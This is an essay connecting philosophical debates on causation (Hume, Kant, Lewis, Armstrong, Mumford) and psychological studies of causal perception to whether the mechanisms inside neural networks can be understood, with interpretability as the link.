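# The limits of human understanding of causal mechanisms, and what they mean for explaining neural networks

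## What it would mean for a mechanism to be beyond understanding

A neural network is a function built from many simple numerical units. Training on data determines the numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, contains hundreds of billions of these numbers, according to Jeffrey in *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms*. Anyone who has the file can read all of the numbers, change any of them and run the network again. Yet the engineers who trained the network often cannot say how it arrives at a given answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

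The puzzle is a recent case of an older question. Since David Hume in the eighteenth century, philosophers have disagreed about whether people ever grasp why a cause must produce its effect, or only learn that one kind of event follows another. Some have argued that humans can never understand certain mechanisms. Asking whether a neural network could be such a mechanism requires a few terms, most of which can be explained using a toilet cistern as an example.

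### Cause, intervention and mechanism

The cistern is the tank behind a flush toilet. After a flush, water runs in through a valve, which is joined by an arm to a float on the water's surface. As the float rises, it gradually closes the valve, so the water stops at the same level every time.

Many statisticians and scientists hold that one thing causes another if changing the first in the right way would change the second. By this standard, the float's height is a cause of the flow of water, because the water keeps running if someone holds the float down. Hume's doubt was about a further idea, that the effect must follow from the cause.

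The words "in the right way" matter a good deal. Suppose a man presses the float down and, as he does so, leans on the supply tap and shuts it. The flow stops, and he concludes that pressing floats down stops water. An intervention is a change that excludes this sort of mistake: it alters one part of a system from outside and leaves the rest free to respond. The philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock gave it four conditions, which appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. For a hand that holds the float, with the flow as the effect in question, they come to this:

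- The hand alone fixes the height of the float, and the water level no longer affects it.
- The hand affects the flow only by way of the float, so there is no leaning on the tap.
- Whatever prompts the hand to move does not also affect the flow by another route. A plumber who presses the float only when the mains pressure drops breaks this condition.
- The other causes of the flow, such as the mains pressure, stay as they were.

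Watching a system is often no substitute for intervening on it. Let *L* be the height of the water in centimetres above the point where the valve starts to close, *F* the height of the float above the same point, and *V* the percentage by which the valve has closed. Someone measures all three over many refills and finds that they always move together. Two pairs of equations fit the measurements equally well:

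- *F* = *L* and *V* = 5*F*
- *F* = *L* and *V* = 5*L*

Under the first pair, the float closes the valve. Under the second, something else that responds to the water, such as a pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank, closes it, and the float has no effect on the valve. Watching more refills will not show which pair is right, because *F* and *L* are always equal. If we hold the float at 2 while the water rises to 20, the valve is 10 per cent closed under the first pair and fully closed under the second. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(*F* = 2) for setting the float at 2, to distinguish this from observing that *F* is 2. The two pairs of equations give the same values for everything one could observe in an undisturbed cistern, but different values for the valve under do(*F* = 2).

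A mechanism is more than a list of causes. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. In the cistern, the entities are the water, float, arm and valve, and the activities are rising, lifting and closing. Their organisation matters because the cistern would not work if the float and valve were swapped, whereas swapping two grains in a heap of sand leaves its weight unchanged. Among other definitions, Stuart Glennan's from 1996 refers to interactions that obey causal laws instead of activities, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*. The definitions agree that a mechanism has parts that act on one another and are arranged in a particular way.

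Machamer and colleagues consider a description of a mechanism complete when it runs from start to finish without gaps, so that each stage produces the next. They call a description with a missing stage a sketch, and it contains black boxes that nobody yet knows how to fill. Most people have a sketch of how a toilet cistern works. They know that the tank refills after they press the handle, but not what happens in between.

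### Predicting, explaining and understanding

Someone who has never looked inside a toilet cistern can still predict its behaviour very well. The hiss of the inflow stops when the tank is full, so silence is a reliable sign of a full tank. But silence does not explain why the tank is full, and muffling the valve with a towel would not raise the water. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the same point about a barometer, whose fall allows people to predict a storm but plays no part in explaining it. A general rule such as "the water always stops at the line" is true, but it does not explain the refill either, because it merely restates what needs explaining. Explaining the refill means showing what produces it, which here means describing how the float, the arm and the valve work.

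Understanding is a state of a person, and the word covers two things that usually occur together when someone understands a cistern. The person may be able to state and use an accurate account of how the cistern works, for instance to calculate where the water will stop if the arm bends. Philosophers sometimes call this representational access. The person may also see how the cistern works, so that the answer seems obvious without calculation. This is called imaginative understanding. One can occur without the other, as when a physicist calculates correctly with a theory that she cannot picture.

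Understanding how something could work also doesn't show that it works that way. In 1954 the molecular biologist James Watson sketched a scheme for how cells put amino acids in the right order to make a protein. He proposed that RNA had holes of different shapes, each fitting a different amino acid, and that neighbouring amino acids then bonded. The scheme is easy to follow. But most of a cell's RNA is in the ribosomes, where proteins form, and biologists soon found that ribosomal RNA was very similar across species whose DNA was very different. Such similar RNA could hardly account for the different proteins those species make. Machamer and colleagues conclude from cases like this that an explanation makes a phenomenon intelligible whether or not it is correct.

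People are also poor judges of their own understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of a person who is asked how a toilet works and may be surprised at how hard it is to explain. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had participants rate how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener, and then write out step by step how four of them worked. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants gave lower ratings after writing the explanations, and they overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

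This may be partly because people mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts produce what it does. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, tested this with 329 students and 41 devices. Students who saw each device whole rated their understanding at 5.37 on average on a seven-point scale, while those who saw it with its parts exposed rated theirs at 4.22. Each group was half the sample. The experiment measured confidence, not knowledge, so it shows how much a picture can change people's sense of understanding but not which group judged itself correctly. A sounder check is to ask people what they can do with their explanation, especially whether they can predict what an intervention would change.

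### How a neural network works

A unit in a neural network takes in some numbers and outputs one. Each incoming connection has a weight, a number that multiplies whatever arrives along it. The unit adds up the results, adds a constant of its own (the bias), and, in one common design, replaces the total with zero if it is negative. The result is the unit's activation.

Take a unit with two inputs, the brightness of two neighbouring points in a picture, on a scale from 0 to 1. Give the left point a weight of 0.8, the right point a weight of −0.6, and the unit a bias of −0.1. If the left point has brightness 0.9 and the right point 0.2, the total is 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.50. Other pictures give other totals:

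| Left point | Right point | Total | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.48 | 0 |

This unit's activation is high where the picture goes from bright on the left to dark on the right, so one could fairly call it an edge detector.

Training sets the weights. Suppose the trainers want this unit to give 1 for the first picture, but it gives 0.50, which is 0.50 too low. A standard rule changes each weight by a small fraction of the shortfall, multiplied by the input on that connection. With a fraction of 0.1, the left weight goes up by 0.1 × 0.50 × 0.9 = 0.045, to 0.845. The right weight goes up by 0.1 × 0.50 × 0.2 = 0.01, to −0.59. The bias, whose input counts as 1, goes up by 0.05, to −0.05. The same picture now gives about 0.59, which is closer to 1.

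A real network has many layers of units, each taking the activations of earlier layers as its inputs. Nobody sets a target for the units in the middle. The trainers compare only the final output with the right answer, which for a language model is usually the next word or piece of a word. A procedure called backpropagation then works back through the layers and calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the error. All the weights are adjusted slightly, and the process repeats over an enormous number of examples. Networks trained this way do develop edge detectors. Barez and colleagues mention a 2014 study in which Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found that the early layers of an image network detected edges, though no programmer had written edge detection into it.

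The numbers in the file specify the network completely, so anyone can predict its output by running a copy on the same input. But a second cistern standing next to the first would also predict when the first one fills up, without helping its owner understand how it works. The numbers don't describe what each part of the network does or how the parts together produce the behaviour. Research that looks for such descriptions is called mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) connects it directly to the philosophers' notion of mechanism. Researchers in the field often intervene on a network by setting an activation to zero, or replacing it with one from another input, and seeing how the output changes. This is easier to do cleanly in software than in almost any other system, because overwriting one number affects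 only what depends on it.

It is harder to know which parts to look for in a network than in a cistern, which can be taken apart by hand. A network can be divided into units and weights, but Williams and colleagues point out that these often don't correspond to any role a person could name. However, Cammarata proposes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most units even in very large models.

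### Practical and principled limits

Some things are not yet understood because of a practical limit, which more data, more effort or better techniques would remove. A glued-down lid on a cistern is one such limit. The length of a network's file is another, at least for a human reader, who would need more than 3,000 years to read a hundred billion numbers at one per second, though a computer can go through them quickly.

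A principled limit comes from the nature of the knower or of the problem, and no amount of further work of the same kind would remove it. In 1872 the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond claimed that science faced such limits and would never know the ultimate nature of matter or of mind. Such claims are hard to assess when they are made, because a long-standing practical limit looks much the same to the people facing it. In 1953 nobody could explain how a cell puts amino acids in order, but biologists largely could by the early 1960s.

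Four things could limit, in principle, our understanding of a mechanism: what people can observe, what a mind can conceive, what anyone can compute in feasible time, and what evidence can settle. A mechanism might be subject to one of these limits but not the others.

A person who takes the lid off a cistern sees the float rise and the water stop. Hume claimed that nobody, however closely they look, also sees that the water had to stop. If he was right, the limit is on observation, and it applies to cisterns as much as to anything more complicated.

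A dog will never form the concept of water pressure, however often it looks into a cistern. The philosopher Colin McGinn has argued that humans are in the same position with certain questions, such as how consciousness arises from matter. He calls this cognitive closure.

Even a small network can require too much computation to test exhaustively. A network whose only inputs are 300 on-off switches has 2³⁰⁰ possible input settings, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody will ever find out what the network does in every case by trying them all. Philosophers call a process epistemically opaque to someone who does not know all the steps that bear on its result, and a process can be opaque because of its size.

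In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was standard at the time found spots in its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) similarly report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several widely used methods for explaining neural networks can produce plausible-looking explanations of untrained networks, whose weights are still random. A plausible explanation from one of these methods is therefore not enough to show that a network contains the mechanism described.

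## Hume's argument that we never observe causal necessity

When one billiard ball strikes another, the second ball rolls away, and most people would say that it had to. In "Of the idea of necessary connexion", a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume asked where we get this idea of necessity. The book had little success. Nine years later, he restated his argument in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, more briefly and with some new examples.

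Causal necessity is the supposed tie between a cause and its effect that means the effect must follow, not just that it regularly does. Hume treated "power", "force", "energy" and "connexion" as nearly the same idea. He concluded that nobody has ever observed such a tie, in billiard balls or in their own minds, and that people get the idea of it from a habit of expecting one event to follow another.

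### The argument

Both books follow the same steps:

1. Every simple idea copies an impression.
2. No impression of necessity comes from watching one body act on another.
3. None comes from willing a limb to move, or from directing one's own thoughts.
4. Seeing the same thing happen many times reveals nothing new in the objects and changes nothing in them.
5. It does change the observer, who starts to expect the effect on seeing the cause.
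6. The idea of necessity must therefore copy that habit of expectation.

In Hume's vocabulary, an impression is a sensation or feeling as it happens, such as the sight of scarlet or a fit of anger. An idea is the fainter version that returns when someone thinks about it later. Hume claimed that simple ideas copy impressions, which commentators call the Copy Principle. It covers only simple ideas because the mind can put complex ones together. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, a person who has seen gold and has seen mountains can imagine a golden mountain. Hume used the principle to check doubtful words, a method he compared to a new kind of microscope. He looked for the impression behind a word, and if there was none, he concluded that the word had no meaning.

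Hume began with physical objects. Someone watching billiards sees one ball touch another and the second ball move, and Hume thought there was nothing more to see. If she could perceive the first ball's power to move the second, he argued, she could predict the result before ever seeing a collision. She would also be unable to conceive of a different result, just as nobody can conceive of a four-sided triangle. But someone who had never seen a collision could not tell whether the second ball would roll, stay put or fly straight up, and even an experienced player can imagine any of these.

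Hume had several answers to the objection that people feel power in themselves whenever they lift an arm. The will moves the tongue and the fingers but not the heart or the liver, and people learn this only from experience. If they felt the power itself, they would know where it stopped, and why. A man whose arm has just become paralysed tries to lift it and feels as much in command as before, so what he feels cannot be a power. Anatomists had also shown that the will moves the arm only indirectly, through muscles, nerves and "animal spirits" (a fluid that physiologists then believed ran through the nerves), and the person lifting the arm is aware of none of this.

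Hume argues that we don't observe causal necessity when we direct our thoughts, either. People have more control over their thoughts than over their passions, and they control their thoughts better in the morning than in the evening, and better when fasting than after a full meal. They learn all this from experience, just as they learn that flames are hot.

Some philosophers had already given up on finding power in matter and concluded that God moves the second ball himself each time the first one hits it. Hume replied that nobody understands how God's will moves a ball either, and that with this theory "we are got into fairy land".

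The remaining possible source of our idea of necessity is repetition. After a single collision, people would say only that one ball moved after the other hit it, but after many they say that the two events are connected. Yet today's collision would have happened the same way without a similar one a year ago, so a hundred similar collisions contain nothing that was missing from the first. Repetition changes only the observer, whose mind now passes at once from the sight of the moving ball to the thought of the other ball rolling away. Hume took this to be the impression he was looking for, since it is the only thing that many cases supply and a single case lacks. He concluded that necessity "is something, that exists in the mind, not in objects."

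A child who burns a hand once will avoid flames from then on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconciles this with Hume's view that causal inference requires repetition by arguing that the child already has thousands of experiences of similar things behaving in similar ways, and applies them to the new case.

Kail, in *Hume on Efficient Causation*, has a good explanation of how people could mistake a habit for a feature of the world. Someone who really grasped a necessary tie could see from the cause alone what its effect would be, and could not conceive of the cause without the effect. A strong habit feels similar, because people expect the effect at once, without any reasoning, and after enough experience find it hard to picture anything else happening.

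Hume accepted that his argument applied to his own theory. He held that seeing a cause makes the mind expect its effect. This is itself a case of causation, and he admitted that people know about it only from experience. They understand what connects one perception to another no better than they understand what connects the motion of one billiard ball to the motion of the next.

### Doubts about the premises

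Hume offered the Copy Principle as a generalisation from experience. He allowed that someone who had seen every shade of blue except one could probably imagine the missing shade, but he thought this exception too unusual to matter. A generalisation from experience cannot rule out further exceptions in advance. If someone claims to have an idea of necessity that copies no impression, Hume cannot reject this counterexample by citing the principle without assuming what he has to prove.

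The idea of necessity may not be simple. Millican (2021), in *Hume on Causation and Causal Powers*, points out that a necessary connection is a relation between two things, and that Hume counted ideas of relations as complex. Millican suggests that Hume was looking for a simple element that power, force and necessity share, which is the thought that one thing is a consequence of another. A person could get this thought by noticing herself infer one thing from another, without needing a special feeling to accompany the inference.

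Barry Stroud makes a more general objection in Read and Richman's *The New Hume Debate* (2000). Hume treats thinking as something like having pictures in the mind. But a picture of a round ball is not the same as the thought that the ball is round, which can be true or false. If Stroud is right, Hume cannot explain even the thought that one ball struck another, which Hume took to be easy to explain.

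These are objections to Hume's account of where the idea of necessity comes from and what the word can mean. His claim that nobody observes necessity depends on the test of foresight, and less heavily on the Copy Principle than that account does. According to the test, anyone who perceived a power could predict its effect without experience and could not conceive of the effect failing to follow.

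One weakness of Hume's test is that being able to conceive of something does not always show that it could happen. Someone who knows no chemistry can imagine water without hydrogen, although the philosopher Saul Kripke argued in 1970 that there could be no such water. The second ball's motion might likewise be necessary even though people can imagine it staying still. But this would not show that anyone observes the necessity. Someone who claims to observe it has a better reply, which is that perceiving a power need not involve foreseeing its effect. She might be unable to predict the first collision she ever sees, yet still see one ball push the other as they collide. Hume's test does not rule this out, and psychologists have since run experiments on whether people have such perceptions.

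The case of the paralysed man is not strong evidence either. To generalise from it, Hume needed the premise that "consciousness never deceives". Without that premise, a false feeling of power in a paralysed arm doesn't prove that healthy people never feel power, just as a mirage doesn't prove that nobody ever sees water.

### Two definitions of cause

Once Hume had found a source for the idea of necessity, he defined a cause in two ways. In modern English, the definitions in the *Treatise* come to this:

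- The regularity definition: a cause comes before its effect and next to it, and everything like the cause stands in the same relation to something like the effect.
- The habit definition: a cause comes before its effect and next to it, and the idea of the one leads the mind to the idea of the other, while the sight of the one leads it to a livelier idea of the other.

Hume calls the pattern in the regularity definition "constant conjunction", meaning that events of one kind always follow events of another. The *Enquiry* drops the requirement that cause and effect be next to each other. Millican suggests that Hume may have had gravity in mind, which acts at a distance.

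The two definitions do not always apply to the same cases. Somewhere on the seabed, two substances may react in the same way whenever they meet, though nobody has ever seen it. This satisfies the regularity definition but not the one based on mental habit, because nobody has formed the habit. Prejudice can satisfy only the habit definition, because people can form a habit of inference without having observed a constant conjunction. Hume's example was people who were so sure an Irishman could not be witty that they took him for a fool even while enjoying his conversation.

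Millican thinks this is a problem only for readers who expect each definition to state exactly what it takes to be a cause. On his account, the regularity definition describes the circumstances in which people acquire the idea of necessity, and the habit definition describes the impression that the idea copies. Other commentators, including Don Garrett and Helen Beebee, reconcile the two definitions by imagining an ideal observer who knows all the conjunctions and forms only the habits that fit them. Kail remarks that such inventive readings make it hard to distinguish Hume's views from the commentator's. Hume does make clear that the regularity definition should take priority when the two conflict. In his rules for judging causes and effects, he tells people to correct their habits to match the real regularities.

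Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid thought that the regularity definition was wrong. Day always follows night and night always follows day, so Hume would have to accept that "night is the cause of day, and day the cause of night". Kail does not consider the objection decisive, because it shows only that the definition fails to match the ordinary concept of a cause. Causation in the world could still be regularity, even if people mean something more by the word. But some regularities are plainly not causal, and a regularity theory has to distinguish them from those that are. The habit definition does not help, since everyone expects morning to follow night.

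In 1843 John Stuart Mill replied that day follows night only as long as the sun keeps shining on a turning Earth. If the sun went out, the night would never end. Mill therefore required an effect to follow its cause unconditionally, whatever else might happen. Night also does not cause day by the standard of intervention, because a giant screen in space that darkened a city at noon would not bring the next dawn any sooner. Both answers go beyond regularity as Hume described it, because they depend on what would happen in circumstances that may never arise.

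Hume had already taken a step in this direction, perhaps without noticing. After stating the regularity definition in the *Enquiry*, he restated it "in other words" as "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". The two definitions are not equivalent. Every fire may warm the room it burns in, but a particular room might have been just as warm without its fire because the sun was coming through the window.

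### Kant's reply

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant argued that people could not see one thing happen after another unless they already took events to follow causal laws. Hume had supposed that people see such sequences first and later, out of habit, come to think of some of the events in them as causes.

Kant compared two observers. One looks over a house from the roof to the ground floor. She could just as well have started at the bottom, and she does not conclude that the roof existed before the ground floor. The other watches a ship drift downstream. He sees it higher up the river and then lower down, and he could not have seen these positions in the opposite order. Both have one perception after another, and neither can see time itself, so they cannot tell from their perceptions alone whether the order belongs to what they see or only to how they look at it. Kant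 answered that the second observer assumes that some rule fixes the order of the ship's positions, so that given what came before, the later position had to follow. On this view, people bring the concept of a cause to experience. They could not have learned it from constant conjunctions, because they need it to recognise that one event followed another.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Kant was looking for a middle ground that does not exist. Hume calls a truth a relation of ideas if denying it leads to a contradiction, and a matter of fact if it does not, so every truth is one or the other. That is right, but Kant could accept it, because the division does not settle how anyone knows a truth. He claimed that people know, without relying on experience, that every event has a cause, even though denying it involves no contradiction.

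P. F. Strawson made a more damaging criticism in 1966. He accused Kant of inferring that events must happen in a certain order from the fact that our perceptions of them must. Given that the ship was upstream first, and that light travels from the ship to the eye, the observer had to see it upstream first, but it does not follow that the ship had to move downstream.

If Kant's argument works, Hume was wrong about where the idea of causal necessity comes from. But the argument would not show that anyone observes the tie between a particular cause and its effect, and Kant agreed that people have to learn from experience what causes what.

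### Three readings of Hume

Hume's argument is about what people can observe and conceive. Commentators have long disputed whether he also drew a conclusion about the world. Some believe he held that causation is only regularity, others that the mind projects necessity onto the world, and others that real powers exist but are hidden.

On the regularity reading, causation in the world is nothing more than constant conjunction. Kripke, whom Galen Strawson quotes in Read and Richman's collection, said that if Hume is right, even God would see nothing relating a cause to its effect except that one follows the other. Millican defends a version of this reading. He cites Hume's rules for judging causes, which assume that people can be right or wrong about causes. He also cites Hume's reply to philosophers who said that matter could not cause thought because no one can see how a movement of matter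 would give rise to a thought. Hume answered that no one can see how any cause gives rise to its effect, and that constant conjunction is enough for things to count as cause and effect.

Hume's claim that necessity exists "in the mind, not in objects" fits this reading poorly, because constant conjunctions are in objects if anything is. Millican regards the claim as the young Hume's dramatic way of saying where the idea of necessity comes from, and notes that Hume left nearly all such statements out of the *Enquiry*.

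Supporters of the projection reading give more weight to Hume's remark that the mind tends to "spread itself on external objects". On this reading, people who call an event necessary are expressing their own readiness to infer it as though it were a feature of the event. Simon Blackburn, who defends a view of this kind, adds that people may still call such judgements true or false. Millican replies that the remark comes in a passage where Hume is explaining a mistake. Stroud, in Read and Richman's collection, worries about the theory as well as the text. He argues that an expectation is a state of a person, and that nobody has explained how spreading it on two billiard balls would produce a thought about the balls.

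John Wright, Galen Strawson and Edward Craig are the main defenders of the hidden-powers reading, often called the New Hume. Wright, as Read and Richman quote him, holds that Hume always believed in "real powers and forces in nature which are not directly accessible to our senses". The *Enquiry* contains a good deal of evidence for this. For example, Hume wrote of the way bodies act on each other that "their force or energy is entirely incomprehensible", which seems to assume that the force exists. Strawson adds that a sceptic cannot justifiably claim to know what the world does not contain. In his view, Hume held that regular succession is all that anyone can know of causation, and later readers turned this into the claim that regular succession is all that causation is.

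Defenders of this reading have to explain how Hume could believe in powers of which, by his own account, people have no idea. Craig answers that Hume cared little about the theory of ideas. Others point to Hume's distinction between conceiving a thing clearly and merely supposing that something of the kind exists. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Blackburn objects that Hume uses this distinction too rarely for the reading to depend so heavily on it. Kenneth Winkler takes the hidden powers to be further regularities, too small or remote for anyone to have noticed yet. Wright and Kail reply that this does not fit the reason Hume gave for people's ignorance of the powers. He said that nobody can work out an effect from its cause without experience, which would still be true if people had stronger microscopes.

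The most serious objection to the New Hume comes from Hume's discussion of free will. He argued that human actions are as necessary as the motions of matter, because both show constant conjunction and both allow people to infer one thing from another. He expected opponents to say that matter has some further necessity that human actions lack, and he answered that nobody can form any idea of it. If he had believed in this further necessity himself, he would have been conceding their point. In *What Hume Really Thought about Causation*, Millican (2019) considers this objection conclusive.

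It is strong evidence, but "conclusive" goes too far. Kail points out that Hume could end the dispute about free will without denying that hidden powers exist. He only had to claim that nobody understands any further necessity, in matter or in minds, and so nobody is entitled to say that one has it and the other lacks it. A passage in the *Treatise* likewise suggests that Hume left room for hidden powers but didn't think much depended on them. He was "ready to allow" that objects may have qualities people know nothing about, and added that if anyone wanted to call these qualities power, "'twill be of little consequence to the world".

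The differences between these readings of Hume matter for what people can understand. If there are hidden powers, Hume found a limit in principle, because something makes the second ball move and no observer will ever know what it is, however good the instruments. If causation is only regularity, a complete list of the regularities would leave nothing out, and the sense that it does would come from the habit of expectation. In a passage that Kail quotes, Hume wrote that discovering this "prevents our very wishes", because people who ask for the tie in the object do not know what they are asking for. On the projection reading, too, the world contains no fact beyond the regularities, but we would still have to explain why people talk as if it did.

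The choice between these readings also affects what someone learns by taking the lid off a toilet cistern. On the regularity reading, she replaces one coarse regularity, that the tank refills after a flush, with several finer ones about its parts. She can now predict more, but each finer regularity is as much a bare fact as the first. On the hidden-powers reading, she gains just as much, but she still does not know the power by which each cause produces its effect, and the same would be true if she examined the chips that run a neural network.

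### Regularities and powers in modern philosophy

David Lewis was the leading defender of the regularity view in the late twentieth century. He described the world as a mosaic of particular facts about what is where and when, and held that laws and causes depend entirely on the pattern of those facts. He needed to separate laws from accidents, which is a general form of Reid's problem. Presumably no lump of gold or uranium-235 anywhere is a mile across. The fact about gold looks like an accident, but the fact about uranium follows from physics, because a lump that large would explode long before anyone could finish making it. Lewis proposed comparing every way of organising all the facts into a system and picking the one that best combines simplicity with information. On his account, the laws are the regularities in that system.

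Lewis's account of causation builds on Hume's remark about what would have happened if the first object "had not been". In the simplest case, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. What would have happened depends partly on the laws, and the laws depend on the mosaic, so Lewis did not need to add a further connection between cause and effect.

D. M. Armstrong argued that if laws are nothing but uniformities, "inductive scepticism is inevitable" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy), because nobody would have any reason to expect the next case to resemble the earlier ones. In *What Is a Law of Nature?* (1983), he proposed that a law is a relation of necessitation between two properties. If being *F* necessitates being *G*, then every *F* is *G*, but every *F* could also happen to be *G* without any law. Lewis objected that calling the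 relation "necessitation" does not enable it to necessitate anything, any more than being called "Armstrong" gives someone mighty biceps. Armstrong's laws also may not answer the sceptic, who can ask why a necessitation that has held so far should hold tomorrow.

Stephen Mumford looks for the tie between cause and effect in things instead of laws. In *Laws in Nature* (2004), he argues that salt has a power to dissolve in water, and that regularities arise because things exercise their powers. In *Getting Causes from Powers* (2011), written with Rani Lill Anjum, he gives up the claim that causes necessitate their effects. A struck match tends to light, but a gust of wind can always prevent it. Mumford and Anjum therefore agree with Hume that the effect might not have followed. But they think causation is more than regularity, because the match has a tendency to light even when the wind stops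 it from lighting.

The disagreement is hard to settle by observation. If two worlds contain exactly the same events, they have the same laws on Lewis's account, but on Armstrong's a regularity could be a law in one and a coincidence in the other. No experiment could reveal which, because its result would be the same in both worlds. Mumford and Anjum, however, think that people feel causal powers at work when they push against something that resists them, which Hume denied.

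## Whether causation can be seen or felt

Hume's argument depends on the premise that someone watching a collision sees one ball move and then the other, but nothing that links them. He supported this premise partly by inviting readers to look for themselves. In 1946, the Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte published nearly a hundred experiments on what people see, and concluded that they do sometimes see one object make another move.

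### Michotte's launching displays

In Michotte's best-known display, viewers sat a metre and a half from a screen and looked through a narrow slit in it at a black square (A) and a red square (B), each 5 millimetres wide. The black square slid up to the red one and stopped, and the red one immediately moved off at the same speed. Viewers reported seeing the black square make the red one move. In Michotte's words, "it is the blow given by A which makes B go". He called this the launching effect. When the black square kept moving after contact, it seemed to push or carry the red one along.

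The "squares" in Michotte's experiment were short pieces of thick lines painted on a paper disc, which turned behind a slit. In other experiments he projected patches of light, and people still saw one patch launch another.

The impression depended heavily on timing. Michotte tested three experienced observers, including himself, by adding a pause between the contact and the red square's departure. With a pause of 70 milliseconds, they reported launching less often. At about 98, they mostly said the red square stuck to the black one before leaving. At 154, they no longer reported launching. Distance mattered less, at least for fast-moving objects. Michotte wrote that even a gap of half a metre did not always destroy the impression. In a later experiment by Yela, with 250 people new to the displays, reports of launching fell from 100 per cent with no gap to 28 per cent with a gap of 90 millimetres.

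White (2025), in *Michotte’s research on perceptual impressions of causality*, ran 14 experiments modelled on Michotte's, using a computer screen and 50 students in each. In the experiment on delays, students rated how far they agreed with three descriptions of what they saw. Their average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, included these:

| Delay at contact | Black made red move by bumping into it | The same, but red "stuck" briefly first | Red moved independently |
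|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.54 | 1.84 | 1.10 |
| 67 ms | 6.22 | 6.12 | 1.72 |
| 100 ms | 5.16 | 7.20 | 1.90 |
| 200 ms | 4.70 | 8.10 | 2.70 |

The launching effect clearly still appeared when the method changed, but Michotte's cut-off did not. Even after a delay of a fifth of a second, few students thought that the red square had moved independently. Gaps also weakened the impression without abolishing it. The average rating for launching was 6.32 with a 3-millimetre gap and 2.68 with a 90-millimetre gap.

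Some of the students may have been reporting what they thought had happened rather than what they saw. White mentions an experiment in which people who first saw a display with a 250-millisecond delay rated it fairly high for causality. After watching one ordinary launch, they rated the same delay much lower. White doubts that how the display looked to them could have changed so quickly.

Contact and good timing do not always produce a strong impression of launching, either. When the red square moved back and forth before the black one reached it, the average rating for launching was 3.84, compared with 8.62 for the ordinary display.

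Hume could accept most of this. All the viewers were adults who had seen thousands of collisions, so the impression might come from habit. Beebee (2009), in *Causation and observation*, points out that Hume was discussing single instances when he wrote that "all events seem entirely loose and separate", so he could have accepted that events start to look connected once a habit has formed. To find out whether the impression comes from habit or reasoning, psychologists have tested infants, used visual aftereffects and studied people whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated.

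### Infants, aftereffects and split brains

Saxe and Carey (2006) note in *The perception of Causality in Infancy* that Michotte had no data from children when he formed his views about how causal perception develops. In 1987 Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble showed two groups of six-month-olds different short films, repeating each film until the infants lost interest. In one, a red brick slid up to a green one, which moved off at once. In the other, the green brick moved off only after a delay. Each group then saw its own film backwards.

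Running the film backwards reversed the direction of movement equally for both groups. But if the infants in the first group had seen the red brick push the green one, they would also notice that the green brick was now doing the pushing. The first group did look longer at the reversed film than the group that had seen the delay. According to *Infants' Physical World*, psychologists take longer looking as a sign that infants find an event new or unexpected.

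Bélanger and Desrochers (2001), in *Can 6-month-old infants process causality in different types of causal events?*, also found that six-month-olds recognised causality in launching events. Kominsky, Li and Carey (2022), in *Infants Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions*, go further and credit infants of this age with "a rich understanding of contact causality". But looking times show only that infants tell two events apart, not how the events look to them. By six months, infants have also had time to see many things bump into each other, and other researchers have found that their sensitivity to causal structure changes over the first year. These studies therefore make it unlikely that the impression requires adult reasoning, but they do not rule out learning.

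Martin Rolfs, Michael Dambacher and Patrick Cavanagh (2013) used visual adaptation instead. If you stare at a waterfall and then look at the rocks beside it, they seem to drift upwards, because the parts of the visual system that respond to downward motion have become less responsive. The researchers asked whether watching many launches would similarly affect how people see launches.

They tested this with ambiguous displays, in which the first disc partly overlapped the second before the second moved. Viewers can see these as a collision or as one disc passing the other. *Atypicalities in Perceptual Adaptation in Autism Do Not Extend to Perceptual Causality* explains that with more overlap, people tend to see the discs at different depths, so that neither hits the other. After watching a long series of launches, viewers were less likely to see the ambiguous displays as causal.

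According to *The Language of Vision*, people who adapted to launches on the left and right of the point they were looking at showed the effect there, but not above or below it, and the affected area moved with their eyes. If seeing many perfect launches had simply made viewers stricter judges, they would have been stricter wherever a display appeared. It is also hard to see why a conclusion reached by reasoning would depend on which part of the retina the light fell on.

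Derek Arnold and colleagues objected in 2015 that viewers might be adapting to how squashy the discs look rather than to whether one moves the other. A 2025 study, *Visual routines for detecting causal interactions are tuned to motion direction*, found that the aftereffect depends on the direction of the launch but holds across a range of speeds. This is some evidence against the objection, because there is no obvious reason for a disc's softness to depend on its direction. Control displays that had similar movements but did not look causal produced no comparable aftereffect.

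In *Dissociating Processes Supporting Causal Perception and Causal Inference in the Brain*, Roser, Fugelsang and colleagues (2005) tested two patients, J.W. and V.P., whose surgeons had cut nearly all of the fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. A picture shown far enough to one side of where such a patient is looking reaches only the hemisphere on the opposite side. The patients and six students watched one ball move towards another and pressed a button to indicate whether the first had made the second move.

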